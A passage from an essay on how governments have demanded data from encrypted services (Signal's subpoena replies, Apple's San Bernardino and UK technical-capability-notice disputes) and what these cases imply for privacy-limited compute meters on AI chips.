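Signal encrypts messages, contacts, groups and profile names so the company cannot read them. When investigators demand records, it can supply an account's creation time and the date it last connected. Signal's *Government Requests* lists eight demands the company has made public since 2016, four of which show how the requests have changed.

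| Published | What investigators requested | What Signal supplied |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | Information about two phone numbers | Creation time and last connection date for one; the other had no account |
| April 2021 | Names, addresses and correspondence | Creation times and last connection dates |
| March 2026 | Only creation and last connection times, for 37 numbers | Data for six; seven had no account and 24 had no data for the period |
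| November 2026 | All account information for four numbers | Creation time and last connection date for one; three had no account |

The Intercept's *Subpoena to encrypted app provider highlights overbroad FBI requests for information* (2016) compared the first of these replies with what other messaging services could have provided. Those services routinely stored users' internet addresses, contact lists, and records of whom they wrote to and when.

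Investigators seem to have adapted their requests. Signal (2021) explained that in the 2021 case they asked for a long list of things that did not exist. The subpoena for 37 numbers asked only for the two facts the company has. Signal (2026) took this as a sign of growing awareness of how little it can provide. The latest subpoena was less precise. According to anoni.net's *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats* (2026), the subpoena's standard instructions also asked for images of cheques and deposit slips, apparently because they were written for banks.

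Signal's design has not stopped the requests, but it has kept the answers short, and the pattern has barely changed in ten years. This is good evidence that not keeping records protects people against demands for them. It is weaker evidence about investigations as a whole, because Signal's published replies do not show what the police found elsewhere. Police can read Signal messages on a seized phone if they manage to unlock it, or turn to companies that keep more records. Marx (2026), in *Lawsuit says feds are abusing the grand jury process*, reports on a lawsuit alleging that federal prosecutors used subpoenas to Bluesky, X and Meta to identify anonymous critics of immigration enforcement.

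The short replies also depend partly on what Signal chooses to store. In November 2026 Google DeepMind published machine-checked proofs about the code that encrypts Signal's one-to-one chats. The proofs cover attackers who control the servers, so they support the claim that Signal cannot read those messages, but they do not cover the servers' own software. Signal could start keeping the exact time of each connection, which it now discards, without breaking any of the proofs. Users have to trust that it won't do so, either by choice or because a government forces it to.

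### When the demand turns to the design

Apple has faced that kind of pressure twice. In 2016 the FBI wanted data from an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. Apple had already handed over the phone's older backups, which it could read on its own servers. But Apple could not read the data on the phone, because it did not have the passcode that protected it. The phone also imposed growing delays between wrong guesses and might erase its data after ten.

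On 16 February 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would remove these obstacles and let the FBI submit guesses from a computer. By Apple's figures, each guess takes about 80 milliseconds:

- Four-digit code: 10,000 guesses × 0.08 seconds = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes
- Six-digit code: 1,000,000 guesses × 0.08 seconds = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours

The FBI could not simply write the software itself, because the phone would accept only code that Apple had signed. The government relied on the All Writs Act to justify the order. Its main precedent for making a company write new software was New York Telephone, a ruling about lending spare telephone lines for a very limited device.

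Apple refused. In a Brooklyn drug case, another judge rejected a similar request and held that the Act did not authorize it. In late March the FBI said an outside party had helped it open the San Bernardino phone, and the government dropped the case. No higher court decided whether the government could have forced Apple to write the code. Malwarebytes' *Signal app insists it's so private it can't provide subpoenaed call data* notes that security experts have opposed every such attempt to get around encryption, but in this case Apple's lawyers and another way into the phone mattered more.

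Apple later offered Advanced Data Protection, which stores the keys for most iCloud data, including backups, only on users' devices, so Apple can't unlock the backups on its servers. Under the standard setting, Apple holds the keys and can unlock the data when it receives a lawful request.

Section 253 of Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the government make demands of this kind by giving a company a technical capability notice. Liberty (2026), a civil-liberties group, describes these notices as secret orders that make companies change their services so that Britain can use its investigatory powers. Recipients are not allowed to reveal what the orders contain, according to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*.

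In January 2025 the Home Office gave Apple a notice requiring access to encrypted backups worldwide, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new back door order over Apple encryption*. Apple responded in February by withdrawing Advanced Data Protection in Britain. Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, ordered a legal review and expressed "grave concern". Britain reportedly withdrew the notice and issued another that applied only to British users. *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Apple went back to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears certain national-security cases, to challenge the narrower demand.

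For almost two years the government refused to say whether any notice existed. On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple one. The tribunal's judgment in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026) did not decide whether the notice is lawful. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) reports that a hearing on that question will take place in the first half of 2027. A government spokesperson told Martin that the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help the police and intelligence agencies.

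Meanwhile, the government has got much of what it wanted. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) reports that, as of 21 November, new users in Britain could not turn on Advanced Data Protection, and existing users would eventually have to turn it off. Apple says it has never built a backdoor, and nothing suggests it has built one here, but it has returned to an older design in which it holds the encryption keys.

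Investigators asked Signal for records and accepted that there were few, but officials asked Apple for a product that would produce the missing data. This may be partly because Apple has far more users and holds years of their photographs and messages. The law also matters, because American prosecutors had to rely on a broad reading of a general statute to cover one phone, whereas Britain's statute let the government demand a lasting change to a whole service. Signal could still face such a demand. In 2023 its president said that it would leave Britain rather than weaken its encryption to comply with a bill then before Parliament.

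### How far each case carries over to chips

The Corona-Warn-App is the most encouraging case for supporters of narrow meters, but its task was simpler. A health warning works even if only the recipient knows about it, whereas a regulator enforcing a limit on computing power has to find out who exceeded it. A chip could privately compare its total with the limit, much as the phones compared identifiers, but someone would eventually have to link a failed check to an owner. The proposed chip registries would provide that link. The system would then resemble TraceTogether, where passers-by could not identify anyone from the codes but the government could turn them into names.

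Having only a few chip makers could protect a narrow design or endanger it. Until April 2020, Germany planned to match contacts on a central server. Such an app needed Apple to lift a restriction on Bluetooth, and Germany changed course after Apple declined. Two phone-software companies limited what many governments' apps could collect. Nvidia could likewise refuse to build a broader sensor, and buyers would have few other suppliers. But a government that wants the sensor also has few companies to persuade. The US government has more leverage over Nvidia than the FBI had over Apple, because Nvidia needs export licences to sell its best chips in many countries.

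Luca's failure could easily recur with chips. If a data centre kept an encrypted log of its jobs and officials held a key, they could invent a reason for an audit, just as officials in Mainz reportedly invented an infection. A cloud provider could notice and object more easily than a restaurant guest, since it has lawyers and would probably see the request, but its customers might never hear of it.

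The legal lesson of pen registers is less certain for chips owned by companies. *Smith* concerned what a person can expect to keep private at home, and US courts give businesses in closely regulated industries less protection. But in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because the hotels had no chance to have the demand reviewed first. A cloud provider's list of tenants resembles a guest register, so a right to review could help against rules that require providers to disclose their customers, which limits on a sensor would not stop.

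The growth of pen-register law is a more direct warning. A meter that cannot read models is easy to present as a minor intrusion that needs few safeguards. Suppose a statute lets officials collect "aggregate workload information" whenever they certify that it is relevant to an inquiry. They begin with operation totals. Later they add per-second power readings, which fit the same phrase but can reveal whether a chip is training a model. A statute that named each permitted reading and required a new decision for each addition would be harder to stretch. It would still need regular review, because changes in how developers use chips might make an old reading more revealing, as happened with pen registers when callers began to enter account numbers by telephone.

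Signal's example is more useful for limiting what a cloud provider knows about its customers' jobs than for limiting what it knows about their identities. A provider that keeps no record of those jobs has none to surrender. But a company that rents out thousands of chips needs to know whom to bill, whereas a messaging service can operate without knowing its users' names. The US remote-access rule now gives the company another reason to know who its customers are.

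Governments are also likely to make stronger security claims about chips. The Mainz prosecutors apologised for misusing health data to find witnesses to an accident. A government that believes a rival state is secretly training a dangerous model would feel less need to apologise. That belief could last for decades, whereas the pandemic apps were gone within three years. The government might also act in secret, as Britain did. It could forbid a chip maker to tell customers that new firmware reads more than the old version did, and attestation would show them only that the firmware had changed.

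A government might not need new firmware either. Apple seems to have met the British demand by withdrawing a protective feature, and Nvidia's confidential mode is a similar feature that hides a customer's work from whoever runs the server. A government could forbid cloud providers from turning that mode on, then order them to inspect what their customers are computing.
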